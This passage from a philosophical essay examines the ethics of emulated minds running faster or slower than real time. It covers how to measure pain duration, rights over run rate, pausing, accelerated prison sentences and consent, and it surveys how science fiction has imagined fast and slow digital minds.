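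The only remaining measure is how long the pain seems to have lasted in retrospect, which Lee admits is a poor thing to care about. An anaesthetic that only erased the memory of an operation would not make the pain harmless. Lee accepts the result anyway and warns that nearly every theory of welfare may have to be rethought, since they nearly all need to add up pleasure and pain.

This argument counts against clock time as much as against subjective time. It is also a reason to doubt Lee's starting point. If a theory can't explain why 15 minutes of agony is worse than five, it has probably left out something that matters, such as how much of the experience there is. That amount could be measured by counting the brain activity that produces the pain, even if the sufferer can't feel the amount. For an emulation, k multiplied by wall-clock time gives exactly that count. Lee set out to reject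 this measure only as an account of how long experiences feel, not as a measure of their quantity.

### The time between ticks

A commenter on Mogensen's post raises an objection, not based on feelings, to using clock speed to measure how much a mind lives through. Raising a processor's clock speed shortens the wait before the next set of signals starts, but it doesn't make signals cross the chip any faster. The commenter argues that this wait matters no more than a period of unconsciousness would.

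The same is true of an emulation that an operator slows down by leaving the machine idle. Suppose a machine can run a mind at up to k = 1,000 and advances it in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At full speed, each step takes 0.1 microseconds. At lower speeds, the machine does the same work for each step, then waits before starting the next.

| Run rate (k) | Time working on one subjective minute | Time waiting | Total |
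|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 seconds | None | 0.06 seconds |
| 1 | 0.06 seconds | 59.94 seconds | 1 minute |
| 1/1,000 | 0.06 seconds | Almost 16.7 hours | 16.7 hours |

If pain occurs only while the machine is working, a subjective minute of it lasts 0.06 seconds of clock time at every speed. These three runs then compare the same way whether we measure the pain in clock time or subjective time.

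Someone who measures experience by clock time could answer that experience continues while the machine waits between updates. Mogensen mentions, in discussing frames, that consciousness might hold its content until the next update, as a liquid crystal screen holds a picture. But a pause is only a longer wait. On this view, if an operator stopped the machine for a century during a headache, the headache would last a century, although the person would notice nothing. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to claim that pain continues through short waits but not long ones, and nothing in the machine determines how long a wait must be for the pain to stop.

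The argument does not cover every way of changing speed. Faster circuits shorten the computation as well as the waits. An analogue chip has no waits to discount, and neither would a living brain if all its chemistry were slowed. In those cases we still have to choose between clock time and subjective time.

### An hour at k = 1,000 and a minute at k = 1/1,000

The table shows how a pain of constant intensity compares, under different measures, with the same pain at ordinary speed. The row on conscious moments assumes that moments always last the same time and that the gaps between them are equally long at ordinary speed.

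| What counts | One wall-clock hour at k = 1,000 | One subjective minute at k = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time | 1,000 hours | 1 minute |
| Wall-clock time | 1 hour | 1,000 minutes |
| Time filled by conscious moments | At most 2 hours | 1 minute |
| Time the machine spends working, if it slows down by waiting | 1,000 hours | 1 minute |

During the hour at k = 1,000, the emulation is in pain for nearly six weeks of its own life. In that time it could try one treatment after another, keep a diary and lose hope of recovery. If pain is measured by clock time, all this is only as bad as one person's hour of pain, and anyone choosing between six weeks of pain in an hour at k = 1,000 and two hours of pain at k = 1 should choose the six weeks, because they take less clock time.

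Measuring pain by clock time also gives very different results for fast minds and copies. A thousand copies in pain for an hour at k = 1 would suffer for 1,000 hours in total by either measure. One mind in pain for the same hour at k = 1,000 goes through as much brain activity as all the copies together, but by the clock its pain counts for only a thousandth as much.

Counting subjective time has an uncomfortable result for fast minds too. At k = 1,000,000, one mind's hour of headache would outweigh an hour of headache for everyone in a city of 900,000 people. This is easier to accept given that the mind experiences 114 years of headache in that hour, which is longer than most people live.

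In the slow case, one subjective minute of pain takes 16.7 hours, so measured by clock time it is as bad as 1,000 minutes of pain at normal speed. Yet the person has only a minute's worth of thoughts and afterwards remembers a minute-long headache, and that memory is correct in every respect they could check from the inside. If clock time were the right measure, a doctor could make a painful operation a thousand times less bad by running the patient a thousand times faster, even though the patient would have all the same thoughts and wince just as often.

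Measuring pleasure by clock time would likewise make the slowest minds anyone could build the best super-beneficiaries. At Grace's middle estimate of computing and storage costs, an owner could run about five billion minds at k = 10^-10 for the price of one at k = 1. If all of them were in the middle of something pleasant, they would count as having five billion times as much happiness, though each would take centuries to experience one subjective second.

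Measuring pain by clock time has some appeal even for the slow mind. A visitor at any time during the 16.7 hours would find somebody in pain and would be right to want to help. But a visitor who arrived halfway through could spare the person only half a minute of pain as the person experiences it. It is harder to accept that the slow mind suffers for 1,000 minutes than that the fast mind lives through 1,000 hours, because the fast mind has 1,000 hours of thoughts, hopes and sensations, while the slow mind has only a minute's worth.

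*The Subject in Subjective Time* tries to explain this intuition. If wellbeing matters only because it matters to somebody, we should ask how much of it there is relative to how much of the person there is. Slowing a mind down stretches both the pain and the person, so the proportion stays the same. If wellbeing were instead a substance that the universe contained, a longer pain would add more of it. The thesis considers a reply from Mogensen that people are nothing more than their feelings, which would leave no separate person to compare the pain with. "Amount of a person" is also no easier to measure than felt duration.

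None of this refutes Mogensen's main claim, which is about felt duration rather than clock time. In the working-paper version, Mogensen calls clock time the natural alternative but offers no positive argument for it, and he gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally. Longer pains might be worse for a reason that does not essentially involve time. If that reason is the amount of pain-producing activity, Bostrom and Shulman have the right formula for emulations even if Mogensen is right about felt duration.

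Doubt about the principle would not make fast minds' pain unimportant in practice. Suppose someone gives subjective time only a 10% chance of being the right measure and the clock a 90% chance, and assumes that both give the same value to an hour of pain at k = 1. The expected badness of an hour at k = 1,000 is then

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9

ordinary hours. The assumption about k = 1 is doing a lot of work, because the two measures have no common unit until somebody chooses a speed at which they agree. Human speed is the natural choice for humans, but an emulation that had always run at k = 1,000 might choose its own, and the same sum would then make an hour of its pain only about 1.1 times as bad as an hour of ours.

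## Who should decide how fast an emulated person runs?

In a 2013 talk in New York, Anders Sandberg asked whether an emulated human has a right to run in real time, so they can take part in ordinary society. George Dvorsky, who reported the talk in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, calls this a matter of "time-rate rights".

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg argues that emulated people need access to real-time interaction if they are to enjoy human rights. Those rights mostly concern dealings with other people and with institutions, and someone who runs much slower or faster than everyone else can't keep those dealings going. At the very least, emulated people would need "I/O rights" to communicate within their own community. But he thinks access to the virtual world alone would not make them equal citizens, because that world depends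 on the physical one, so they may also have a right to contact with the world outside the simulation. Hanson quotes this passage in Overcoming Bias' *Random Rights Are Bad*.

Suppose a court allows 30 days to appeal against an order slowing someone down to k = 1/1,000. If the order takes effect at once, the person has 43 subjective minutes to find a lawyer, read the ruling and appeal.

The speed a person needs to stay in touch depends on whom they need to reach. If most people were ems at k = 1,000, as Hanson expects, an em running at human speed would be as isolated as a slow em is among humans. Sandberg's argument therefore supports a right to match the pace of the people and institutions one has to deal with, rather than a right to k = 1.

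Hanson objects that such rights remove options. Computing costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a rule that everyone must run at k = 1 would make life about a thousand times as expensive for an em that would otherwise run at k = 1/1,000. This would probably reduce the number of such ems rather than improve their lives. A commenter replies that this doesn't follow if ems can waive the right. Limiting the right to important occasions would also make it much cheaper. An em at k = 1/1,000 lives about nine subjective hours a year, so one extra hour at k = 1, for a hearing or a vote, would add only 11% to its yearly computing bill.

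### What a slow person loses

Slowing someone down removes no moment from their experience, and they would never know in a sealed virtual world. But they lose time with everyone outside. At k = 1/1,000, a parent would experience less than a week before their newborn daughter outside turned 18.

They can also expect a shorter life. Suppose there is a 1% chance each calendar year that an emulation shuts down for good, because the hardware fails or its owner goes bankrupt. The emulation can then expect to last 100 calendar years, and

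expected subjective life = 100 × k years.

That is 100,000 years at k = 1,000 and about five weeks at k = 1/1,000.

Some dangers depend on subjective time rather than calendar time. After enough experience, a person might lose the will to live or become too set in their ways to earn a living. If these dangers add a 1% risk per subjective year to a 1% risk per calendar year, a person running at k times normal speed has an expected subjective life of k/(0.01 + 0.01k) years.

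| Run rate (k) | Expected subjective life if all risk follows the calendar | If an equal risk also follows subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 100 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 100,000 years | Almost 100 years |

When both risks apply, speeding up from k = 1 can at most double a person's expected life, while slowing down can still take away nearly all of it. A contract that promised subjective years instead of calendar years would help only if the company lasted long enough to keep it, and at k = 1/1,000, 80 subjective years take 80,000 calendar years.

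### Sleep, coma or death

Pausing an emulated person is more like a coma than sleep. A sleeper also loses consciousness and later carries on, but their brain stays active and wakes by itself, whereas a paused emulation depends on somebody to restart it. Bostrom and Shulman use the coma comparison for emulation itself, arguing that someone could survive having their brain emulated much as a patient survives a coma. A paused person doesn't deteriorate as a coma patient may, but their chance of waking depends on the storage, the money and the owner's goodwill all lasting.

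At the same 1% yearly risk, somebody who normally runs at k = 1 can expect roughly 100 more subjective years. If an operator pauses them for ten years, they have a 90% chance of ever resuming, so they lose nearly ten years of expected life. If the pause lasts a century, they lose 63. If they do resume, they won't remember the pause, but friends and family may have died during it.

A pause that never ends is no better for the person than deletion. Martine Rothblatt warns in IEET's *Human Rights for Cyberconscious Beings* that, without protective laws, the creator of conscious software is free to "save and close it". Dvorsky's list of rights for emulations includes one against being shut down unwillingly. An owner could easily evade that right by slowing somebody to k = 10^-10, so that each subjective second took 317 years, and truthfully claiming that the program was still running.

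Pausing an emulation can also be kind. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's worry about damaged emulations that nobody can cure. If it would be wrong to switch off a human in the same condition, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation, and society could end up supporting many emulated "patients". Pausing them would prevent further suffering, require only storage, and leave open the chance of a cure. For someone whose life is mostly misery, that seems better than continuing to run or being deleted.

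BioEdge also asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. Running an emulation for one second per century would satisfy that wording. A guaranteed minimum of subjective time per calendar year would be harder to evade and would cover both slowing and pausing. People who had asked in advance to be slowed or paused while waiting for a cure could be exempt.

### A thousand years in nine hours

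In a 2013 blog post, *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered what forced acceleration could do to a prisoner. Daniel Pelka's mother and stepfather had just received life sentences with a 30-year minimum for starving, torturing and murdering the four-year-old. Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate" and listed ways technology might make sentences more severe. One was to upload a criminal's mind and run it at k = 1,000,000, so that a 1,000-year sentence would take less than nine hours. Several centuries of rehabilitation would take a few more hours.

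Roache doubted that sped-up sentences for uploaded criminals would ever be practicable, because philosophers may never settle whether uploading transfers the criminal, kills them or makes a copy. She expected such a sentence to be much cheaper than keeping somebody alive in prison for 1,000 years, but speed doesn't make it cheaper, since a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed. At the 2026 memo's $8,000 per subjective hour, 1,000 years would cost $70 billion. A British prison place costs just over £30,000 a year, according to The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*. For an emulated prisoner to cost no more than that, a subjective hour would have to cost less than about £3.50.

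The idea became notorious in March 2014, after the magazine Aeon interviewed Roache and two colleagues, Sandberg and Hannah Maslen. The Daily Mail described her as a scientist, and someone on Twitter compared her to the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele. Roache replied in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of these punishments and was studying the questions they raise. She admitted to a commenter that the first post was unusually emotional and should have made this clearer. Murdock (2021) still wrongly reported, in *The Future Of Prison Might Be 1,000-Year Sentences*, that Roache's team was developing the technology.

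Ari Schulman made a more careful criticism in The New Atlantis. He did not object to discussing dangerous technologies in advance, but he thought that Roache had argued at length for these punishments and hardly at all against them, and had then called the discussion neutral exploration. Schulman is right about the balance of the original post, although the post ends by saying that what counts as humane is debatable. Roache answered that she had been arguing since 2008 for assessing technologies ethically before they arrive.

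### What is a sentence meant to take away?

An ordinary prisoner spends years in confinement and misses the same number of years outside. Whoever controlled an emulated prisoner's speed could set the two lengths of time separately.

| A 30-year sentence served | Subjective time in confinement | Calendar time away from the world |
|---|---|---|
| At k = 1 | 30 years | 30 years |
| At k = 1,000,000 | 30 years | 16 minutes |
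| As a pause | None | 30 years |

Which of these punishments is right depends on what punishment is for. If the aim is to keep a dangerous person away from the public, the pause does this for the full 30 years, but the accelerated sentence does it for only 16 minutes. If the aim is reform, a pause is useless, while acceleration allows decades of therapy. Roache (2014), in *More cyborg justice*, suggests that centuries of treatment might reform even offenders who now seem beyond help, but asks whether it would be fair to hold somebody that long on the off-chance that it works.

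Roache is mainly interested in retribution, the view that criminals deserve a penalty in proportion to their crime. She argues that the sentence Daniel's murderers received is less severe than their crime, since nobody would choose his fate over their 30 years in prison. A strict retributivist might then have to accept a harsher sentence if technology could provide one that was still humane. The philosopher David Wallace replied under the original post that whips and racks could already make punishments match such crimes. He argued that Britain, by refusing to use them, has already rejected the idea that a punishment must cause as much suffering as the crime did. Roache answered that there may be room for punishments that are harsher than present sentences but fall short of torture.

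Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, doubted that there is any such room. Most prisoners would rather live in prison than die, so extra years may be a benefit to them. If the years are bad enough to be worse than nothing, inflicting them is torture. This dilemma is sharper for an emulation than for a human prisoner. Thirty years in prison use up a large part of a human life, but an emulation that doesn't age would get out after 16 minutes with the rest of its life still ahead. The extra years would do harm in another way if Hanson is right that a mind grows inflexible after about a century of experience. A 1,000-year sentence would then ruin the prisoner's mind long before it ended. (The whole argument also assumes that subjective time is what counts in punishment, which is as disputed as it is for pain.)

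Isolation gives a stronger reason to call the sentence torture. Luke Davies, writing on Practical Ethics, considers a drug that speeds up only a prisoner's thoughts. No one else could keep up, so the prisoner would be alone with those thoughts until the drug wore off. The American Conservative's *Solitary Confinement’s Horrors Laid Bare for Eternity* compares this to solitary confinement, which many prisoners already endure.

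Virtual surroundings run at the same k would give an uploaded prisoner something to see and do, but no company. Any teacher, therapist or guard who stayed with the prisoner would have to live through the same centuries, and a one-hour visit from someone at human speed would seem to the prisoner to last 114 years. Mistakes also could not be corrected in time. If new evidence cleared the prisoner and a judge ordered their release within five minutes, they would still serve another nine and a half years before the order took effect, and an appeal heard the next morning would come too late.

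Sandberg, replying to Davies, is less sure that a very long sentence would make life not worth living, because people adapt to bad conditions better than they expect. But he also finds reform and public protection more plausible aims than retribution, and extra suffering serves neither of those aims. That seems right, so there is little reason to make anyone experience a thousand years of punishment, whatever speed they run at.

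Speeding up a short sentence is easier to defend. Thiriot (2017), in *Altering Prisoners’ Sense of Time*, opposes altering how prisoners experience time, but notes that it could work in either direction, and that somebody might experience a ten-year sentence in two years. For an emulation this means k = 5, and a parent could return to a child who was two years older instead of ten. Roache finds it "quite horrifying" that people now enter prison young and never leave, and thinks it would be better to achieve the aims of punishment humanely and quickly if anyone knew how. In the Aeon interview, which Gizmodo Australia excerpts, she asks whether imprisonment seems humane only because it is familiar. A prisoner with company and a way to stop could reasonably choose the faster sentence, but a court that imposed it would raise most of the problems above.

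### Speed for those who can pay

Money would determine most people's speed in Hanson's economy, without any court's involvement. This isn't always bad for the poor. The retiree whose savings would pay for only one subjective year can instead live on the interest at k = 1/22. With a 1% yearly risk of shutdown, they can expect about four and a half subjective years. Forbidding them to run that slowly would shorten their expected subjective life.

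The unfairness is greater in politics. If a council of ems at k = 1,000 debates a new law for a week of their own time, people at human speed have ten minutes to hear about it and object. One commenter on Overcoming Bias takes Hanson to be defending the right of rich ems to run too fast for the poor to talk to, just as rich people may move to a private island. But people on an island still live at the same pace as everyone else, so a letter of protest can reach them before they make a decision.

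Long consultation periods can't fully solve this, because giving someone at k = 1/1,000 a subjective month to respond would take 82 years. A more practical solution would be for the state to pay to run slow citizens faster during votes and hearings. Guaranteeing everyone a decent speed all the time would be harder. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction, because digital minds can multiply quickly. If an em and all its copies could each claim the guarantee, and their number doubled every day, there would be more than 1,000 claimants after ten days.

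### Consent from people who cannot refuse

Hanson answers most worries about speed by saying that ems would choose their own lives. Before making a copy, an em would negotiate the copy's job and home with employers and landlords, and speed could be one of the terms. But the overview of *The Age of Em* describes wages near subsistence and lives spent mostly at work. An em that turned down an employer's terms might have no other way to pay for its hardware. A right to run in real time would do little for a worker whose employer insisted that it waive that right.

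Copying makes the problem worse. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI able to give informed consent should not work without it, but that consent doesn't reliably protect the AI. Someone may have engineered it to consent, or one unusually compliant individual may copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. Suppose an employer wants workers it can pause whenever there is no work, and 999 out of 1,000 applicants refuse. The employer can hire the one who agrees and make 1,000 copies, so every worker has consented and the refusals have had no effect.

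Consent is also hard to withdraw at an unusual speed. If a worker at k = 1,000 asks an official for help and gets an answer in an hour, the wait lasts about six weeks for the worker. They would need a control that returned them to human speed immediately, without anyone's approval. A paused worker can't withdraw consent at all, so any agreement to a pause would need a fixed end date and someone independent of the employer with the power to restart the worker. With safeguards like these, the emulated person is the best judge of their own speed, because only they know what they would miss. Otherwise, whoever owns the hardware decides in practice. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky warns that someone who controls a digital person's environment could have "almost unlimited control over them", and concludes that digital people would need effectively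 enforced human rights.

### How policy writing treats the two directions

Writers on the ethics of digital minds have mostly discussed speeding up and slowing down separately.

| Source | Speeding up | Slowing down or pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's 2014 paper | Isolates the emulation from slower people | Also isolates it; real-time access is the remedy for both |
| Gizmodo | Covered only by the general idea of time-rate rights | A right not to be shut down against one's will |
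| Roache | A way to lengthen punishment or rehabilitation | Freezing criminals to delay punishment, mentioned as an idea from a novel |
| Bostrom and Shulman | A possible benefit for uploaded humans | Saving AI systems so that people can revive them later |

Only Sandberg treats speeding up and slowing down alike, because he is concerned with contact between people. The two have the same effect on contact but not on length of life, since forced slowing can take away nearly all the subjective time someone could have expected. Forced acceleration is worse in a different way, because it can put someone through centuries of misery before anybody notices.

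No prominent law or bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to mention run rate, which is unsurprising because nobody has emulated a person. Aguirre's 2025 proposal to cap operations per second would limit an emulation's speed, but it is meant to protect humanity from AI rather than to protect the emulation. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that the danger of creating AI that threatens humanity interacts with the danger of mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. For example, a speed cap could make people safer but cut the capped mind off from faster ones.

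Bostrom and Shulman suggest one way to ease that conflict. Writing about present AI systems, they recommend that developers permanently store enough information to reconstruct the most advanced ones, and ideally the full state of each copy when it stops running. They think it may be reasonable to spend around 0.1% of a system's running costs on this storage. Society could then restrict a potentially dangerous system now and compensate it once better safeguards exist.

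Running an emulated person faster after a safety pause could make up for some of what the pause took away. Suppose the authorities pause someone for 20 years and then find that they were harmless. Running them at twice normal speed (k = 2) for the next 20 years would give them all the subjective time they had missed. But it would not bring back a parent who died during the pause, and if the risk of shutdown was 1% a year, the person had an 18% chance of not surviving the pause at all.

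## How has fiction imagined fast and slow minds?

Authors have mostly imagined the minds of the poor running slowly and those of workers, fighters and prisoners running fast. Few let characters choose their own speed. Some worked out the effects of changing a mind's speed in enough detail that readers can check their arithmetic, though the stories are not evidence about what engineers can build.

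### The poor run slow

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), emulated people called Copies run at least 17 times slower than a living brain. The book opens in June 2045, when a Copy of Paul Durham, a Sydney man, wakes in a virtual flat. Durham's four earlier Copies all shut themselves down within 15 subjective minutes, or a little over four hours of ordinary time.

Egan's numbers are consistent. When the original Durham speaks, the Copy hears a squeak and then a replay four octaves lower, at one-sixteenth the frequency. Anyone visiting a Copy in person must slow their own thinking to match. An afternoon with a great-grandfather then takes half a week, so most relatives send video recordings instead.

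Egan's speed for the Copy is also a fair guess. The Copy runs on a cubic metre of optical crystal containing over a billion processors, or roughly one for every 86 neurons. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku had about 60 neurons on each node and ran at k = 1/32. The match is partly luck, since the two machines have little in common, but Egan's figure is far closer to the speed of present simulations than a million-fold speed-up is.

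The original Durham controls everything about the Copy's existence, and having the same mind as Durham doesn't protect the Copy. Software standards require every Copy to have a way to shut itself down, but Durham didn't wake this one until he had found somebody to disable that feature. He has also cut off the Copy's calls to the outside world. The Copy thinks about slitting his wrists but realises that Durham would probably run him again from the beginning without the knife.

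How fast the other Copies run depends on how much money they have. The richest have trust funds that own their computers. Everyone else buys processing power on a global exchange and moves around the world to wherever it is cheapest, often running tens or hundreds of times slower than living people. According to Fantasy Literature's review, Moore's law has failed in this world and computing keeps getting more expensive, so Copies who run out of money are paused until some is available. A slow Copy can't hold down a job, and without a job it can't afford to run faster. Hanson's slow retirees are stuck in much the same way, though computers get cheaper in their economy.

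Poor Copies meet in Slow Clubs, where everyone agrees to run at the speed of the slowest person present. Hanson estimates that a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed, so the faster guests lose only calendar time by slowing down. Speeding up the slowest guest to match the others for the evening would cost no more per subjective hour, but that guest would have to pay sooner.

Some Copies, who call themselves the Solipsist Nation, stop caring about the outside world altogether. Being poor matters less to them, since nobody in a sealed simulation can feel it slow down. But the law in Egan's world treats Copies as software, and a recession or a hostile government could still end them. A solipsist running at k = 1/1,000 is exposed to these risks for a thousand calendar years for every year of life they experience.

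In Neal Stephenson's *Fall; or, Dodge in Hell* (2019), the dead share a single simulated world and therefore a single speed. The world speeds up when the organisations running it add computers and slows down as more of the dead arrive. Roughly,

k = computing available / (number of minds × computing each needs at k = 1).

If the machines could run a million people at k = 4, they could run four million at k = 1 and eight million at k = 1/2. The inhabitants wouldn't feel the difference, but living people watching them would see their history speed up or slow down. In Egan's market, each Copy pays for its own speed, whereas in Stephenson's world every new arrival slows everyone down a little, rich or poor.

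The system is harsher in the television comedy *Upload* (2020–2025), where a company runs the digital afterlife as a resort. Residents on the cheapest plan live on a lower floor and get two gigabytes of data a month. When they use it up, they freeze until the next month. The hero, Nathan, moves there to get away from his girlfriend, who controls the account he depends on, and he soon freezes too.

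The joke is about mobile phone contracts, but the arrangement makes some sense. A resident who lives normally for ten days and freezes for 20 uses as much computing as one who spends all 30 days at k = 1/3. But only the first can hold an ordinary conversation with the living, during those ten days. Freezing, as in *Upload*, is therefore better than running slowly for a poor resident who wants to keep a job or a marriage.

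### A person computed out of order

Durham wants his Copies for experiments on the order in which a mind's states are computed. A person inside a sealed simulation can't tell how slowly the computer is working through their states, so he wonders whether they could tell if it worked through them in the wrong order. In one experiment, the computer jumps the Copy's mind ten seconds into the future and then computes the missing seconds backwards, but the Copy still experiences them forwards.

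Durham reasons that if neither the speed nor the order of the states matters, they may not need a computer at all. The right states might exist somewhere among the scattered events of the universe, and the person would experience them as one continuous life. He calls this the dust theory and uses it to sell billionaires a place in a simulated computer. He plans to run it for a minute or two and then switch it off, assuming that it will carry on by itself.

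The experiment has an obvious flaw. A computer can't produce the Copy's mind as it is at the end of the ten seconds, including its memories of them, without first computing the seconds that formed those memories. A reader makes this objection in *Dust*, a web page on why the theory is unconvincing.

In *The Dust Theory*, a set of questions and answers about the novel, Egan agrees that the jump would almost certainly be impossible. He suggests a version that would work, in which the computer first calculates all ten seconds in some obscure code and then produces the ordinary version of each state in any order. He left this out of the novel because he thought the idea was already complicated enough for most readers.

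The repair weakens the experiment, because if the coded calculation already gave the Copy those ten seconds of experience in the right order, the backward run might add nothing. Egan also accepts that neither version of the experiments proves anything. The Copy's final state follows entirely from its first one, so it would report the same experience however the computer did the work. By the same argument, nobody can feel their own run rate, but it doesn't follow that a scrambled computation produces any experience.

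The steps of a brain simulation have to run one after another, so a program that could skip thousands of them would avoid most of the limits on fast emulation. A reader told Egan about Hashlife, an algorithm that can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a simple world of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Egan doubts that Hashlife would help simulate a human body, because it works unevenly and does little to speed up patterns that perform complex calculations.

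He doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, though he has yet to hear a purely logical refutation. He objects that the universe is too orderly. If every arrangement that contained observers were real, far more observers would be surrounded by chaos than by regular physical laws.

In the second half of the novel, the theory turns out to be true, and computing power no longer limits how fast minds can run. Durham's customers live in a computer that grows forever, and within 7,000 years of their own time, life on a simulated planet has evolved from bacteria to intelligent swarms of insect-like creatures. Durham then finds that he can no longer pause the planet or slow it beyond a certain point, which is the first sign that the swarms' account of reality is displacing his own.

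Egan now regrets how casually he treated that planet. Evolving intelligence this way would make billions of creatures struggle, suffer and die, and he thinks anyone who did it would be "utterly morally bankrupt". Running evolution quickly makes it far easier to inflict on others, because the person who starts it doesn't have to wait.

### Fast minds in slow company

In Egan's later novel *Diaspora* (1997), software minds called "citizens" control their own speed. They normally think hundreds of times faster than flesh-and-blood humans, but they can slow down, or have themselves stored for the length of an interstellar voyage.

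When two citizens want to visit the humans left on Earth, they borrow abandoned robot bodies and slow their minds to match. They later return to warn of an approaching burst of gamma rays. Their speed doesn't help, because they have to make their case at the pace of an ordinary meeting, to people who suspect a trick. Engineers and economists would recognise the problem, since thinking faster doesn't make a limb move or a committee vote any sooner.

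The American writer Frederik Pohl had used the same mismatch for comedy. In *The Annals of the Heechee* (1987), the narrator, Robinette Broadhead, has died and lives on in computer storage. He thinks so fast that a living person's sentence takes him an age to hear, and he does many other things while he waits for it to end. Pohl doesn't tie this speed to a budget, and the question of cost hardly comes up, perhaps because Broadhead was already extremely rich when he died.

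Much of the boredom would be avoidable, because an emulation that could change speed would slow down for the conversation, as Egan's citizens do. Hanson similarly expects subordinates to speed up to talk with fast bosses. The drawback of slowing down would be whatever the emulation missed among faster minds in the meantime.

Pohl's series also includes a different kind of slowness. The Heechee, the aliens of the title, are hiding inside a black hole, where gravity slows time.

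In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), digital minds can run faster than humans but need human company to grow up. Ana, a former zookeeper, helps to raise these "digients", which begin as pets and learn as children do. Some people try to save time by running digients at high speed in a private world without humans, hoping they will educate themselves. Instead, the digients drift into loose groups, and whatever routines they started with fall apart. Ana concludes that it takes twenty years to acquire twenty years' worth of common sense.

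The arithmetic partly supports Ana's conclusion. Suppose a digient needs human company for a tenth of its subjective life. It has to run at k = 1 for that tenth, so its average speed can't exceed 10, however fast it runs the rest of the time. Twenty subjective years of growing up would then take at least two calendar years. But Ana's conclusion holds only as long as the parents are biological. An emulated Ana could run at k = 1,000 alongside her digient and raise it in about a week. Raising it would still take twenty subjective years of somebody's attention, which is the scarce resource in Chiang's story.

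Owners can stop the digients as well as speed them up. *On Incompressibility*, an essay on the novella, describes how the company behind the digients fails, their software platform becomes obsolete, and many of them are suspended or sold, until only about 20 people still look after theirs. Ana keeps hers, Jax, running for more than a decade, and her problem is whether he will have anywhere to live rather than how fast he could think.

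### Overclocked for work

In the animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023), companies and then governments upload people to get work out of them. The uploads can "overclock", or speed themselves up, to finish a job or win a fight. The blogger joshnroy describes them as human intelligence running faster, with the same emotions and disagreements as before.

The series is based on short stories by Ken Liu. The podcaster Eric Molinsky interviewed Liu and the show's creator, Craig Silverstein, for *Imaginary Worlds*. Liu calls uploading "a hardware upgrade for human cognition". In an excerpt from the first story, read on the podcast, a company secretly keeps its dying engineer, David Kim, as software for designing circuits. The software is faster than David ever was and never gets tired.

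A faithful emulation would get tired, because it would copy tiredness too. The company tries to avoid this by copying only the parts of David that it thinks he needs for circuit design, and leaving out language. The software makes odd mistakes, so the engineers load more of him until the mistakes stop. By then he is a person again and is searching the internet for his wife and daughter. In the show, uploads also become more productive after engineers restore their emotions. Liu and the show's writers side with Hanson against Caplan in doubting that the best worker is the most robot-like one. Their view may also reflect the needs of storytelling, since a David who was happy to design circuits forever would have given them little to write about.

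In *Pantheon*, a flaw in the uploads' code damages their minds, and the damage grows as they use more processing power, so running faster wears them out sooner. Laurie, the first successful upload, is already failing when she explains this to David, and he uses up what remains of his own mind diverting a missile and spreading her message to the world. Nothing in the engineering suggests that a correctly running emulation would wear out like this. But if the damage depends on how much a mind has computed, the result resembles Hanson's prediction that ems will become inflexible after about a century of experience. A faster upload would experience the same length of life in fewer calendar days, so a father like David would see less of his daughter growing up.

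*AMC’s animated series “Pantheon” is relevant to our interests*, a post for readers worried about AI, treats the show as a story of "fast take-off", in which machine minds become powerful too quickly for society to respond. That description fits the first season, where a few uploads bring down the internet within weeks of escaping. The season is less like the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, because the uploads spend their effort on fighting and finding a cure rather than building faster computers. By the second season, millions of people have uploaded and electricity has become scarce. In the finale, power collectors surrounding a star end the shortage and supply billions of simulated worlds.

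In *Lena* (2021), a short story by qntm, speed gets little attention. It is written as a dry encyclopaedia article about the first brain scan that anyone could run, named after its subject, Miguel Acevedo. The story's title comes from a photograph of a model, which engineers used for decades as a standard test image. Anyone with a copy of the file can start Acevedo from the same saved moment, set him to work and delete him, and there are standard procedures for making him cooperate.

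By the time of the article, Acevedo's copies have lived for more than 150 billion subjective years. Over a century, that could be 1.5 billion copies at k = 1 or 1.5 million at k = 1,000. The computing would cost about the same, and nobody in the story seems to care which it was. The main limit on Acevedo's usefulness is that the world keeps changing after his scan, so each new copy wakes up further out of date. Shulman's proposal to keep restarting workers from their most productive moment would have the same problem.

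qntm later wrote an essay insisting that the story isn't about uploading. *Lena* describes workers whom employers treat as interchangeable and discard when they've finished with them, and qntm's point is that such people already exist. The person who posted the essay to MetaFilter, in *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), observed that the site's earlier discussion of *Lena* had been almost entirely about hypothetical uploads. It's a fair complaint, though the story would lose much of its force if Acevedo could quit.

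### The interrogator's dial

In Richard Morgan's novel *Altered Carbon* (2002), a device at the base of the skull records each person's mind so that it can move to a new body. The recording also makes people easy to torture. Interrogators load the hero, Takeshi Kovacs, into a virtual room where time runs much faster than outside, and if the torture kills him there, they can start again.

Morgan's courts stop minds, whereas the interrogator speeds them up so that a victim experiences as much time as possible before friends can find them. Criminals sentenced to storage experience nothing while years pass outside, and the courts rent or sell their bodies in the meantime. A convict can finish a long sentence feeling no older and find their family old or dead.

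*White Christmas* (2014), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, has the most extreme acceleration of any of these stories. Its "cookies" are digital copies of living people, and a man named Matt trains them as household assistants. When one copy refuses to work for her original, Greta, Matt makes the copy experience six months with nothing to do in a few seconds of real time, and she gives in. If it took five seconds, she was running at about k = 3,000,000.

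Matt later gets a murder confession out of another copy, Joe, who believes the two of them have shared a snowbound cabin for five years. Matt is a living man and can't be sped up, so Joe must run at something like k = 1 while they talk. The five years would have to pass between their conversations, when Joe could run faster. This fits the script, perhaps by accident, because the two men have barely spoken in that time.

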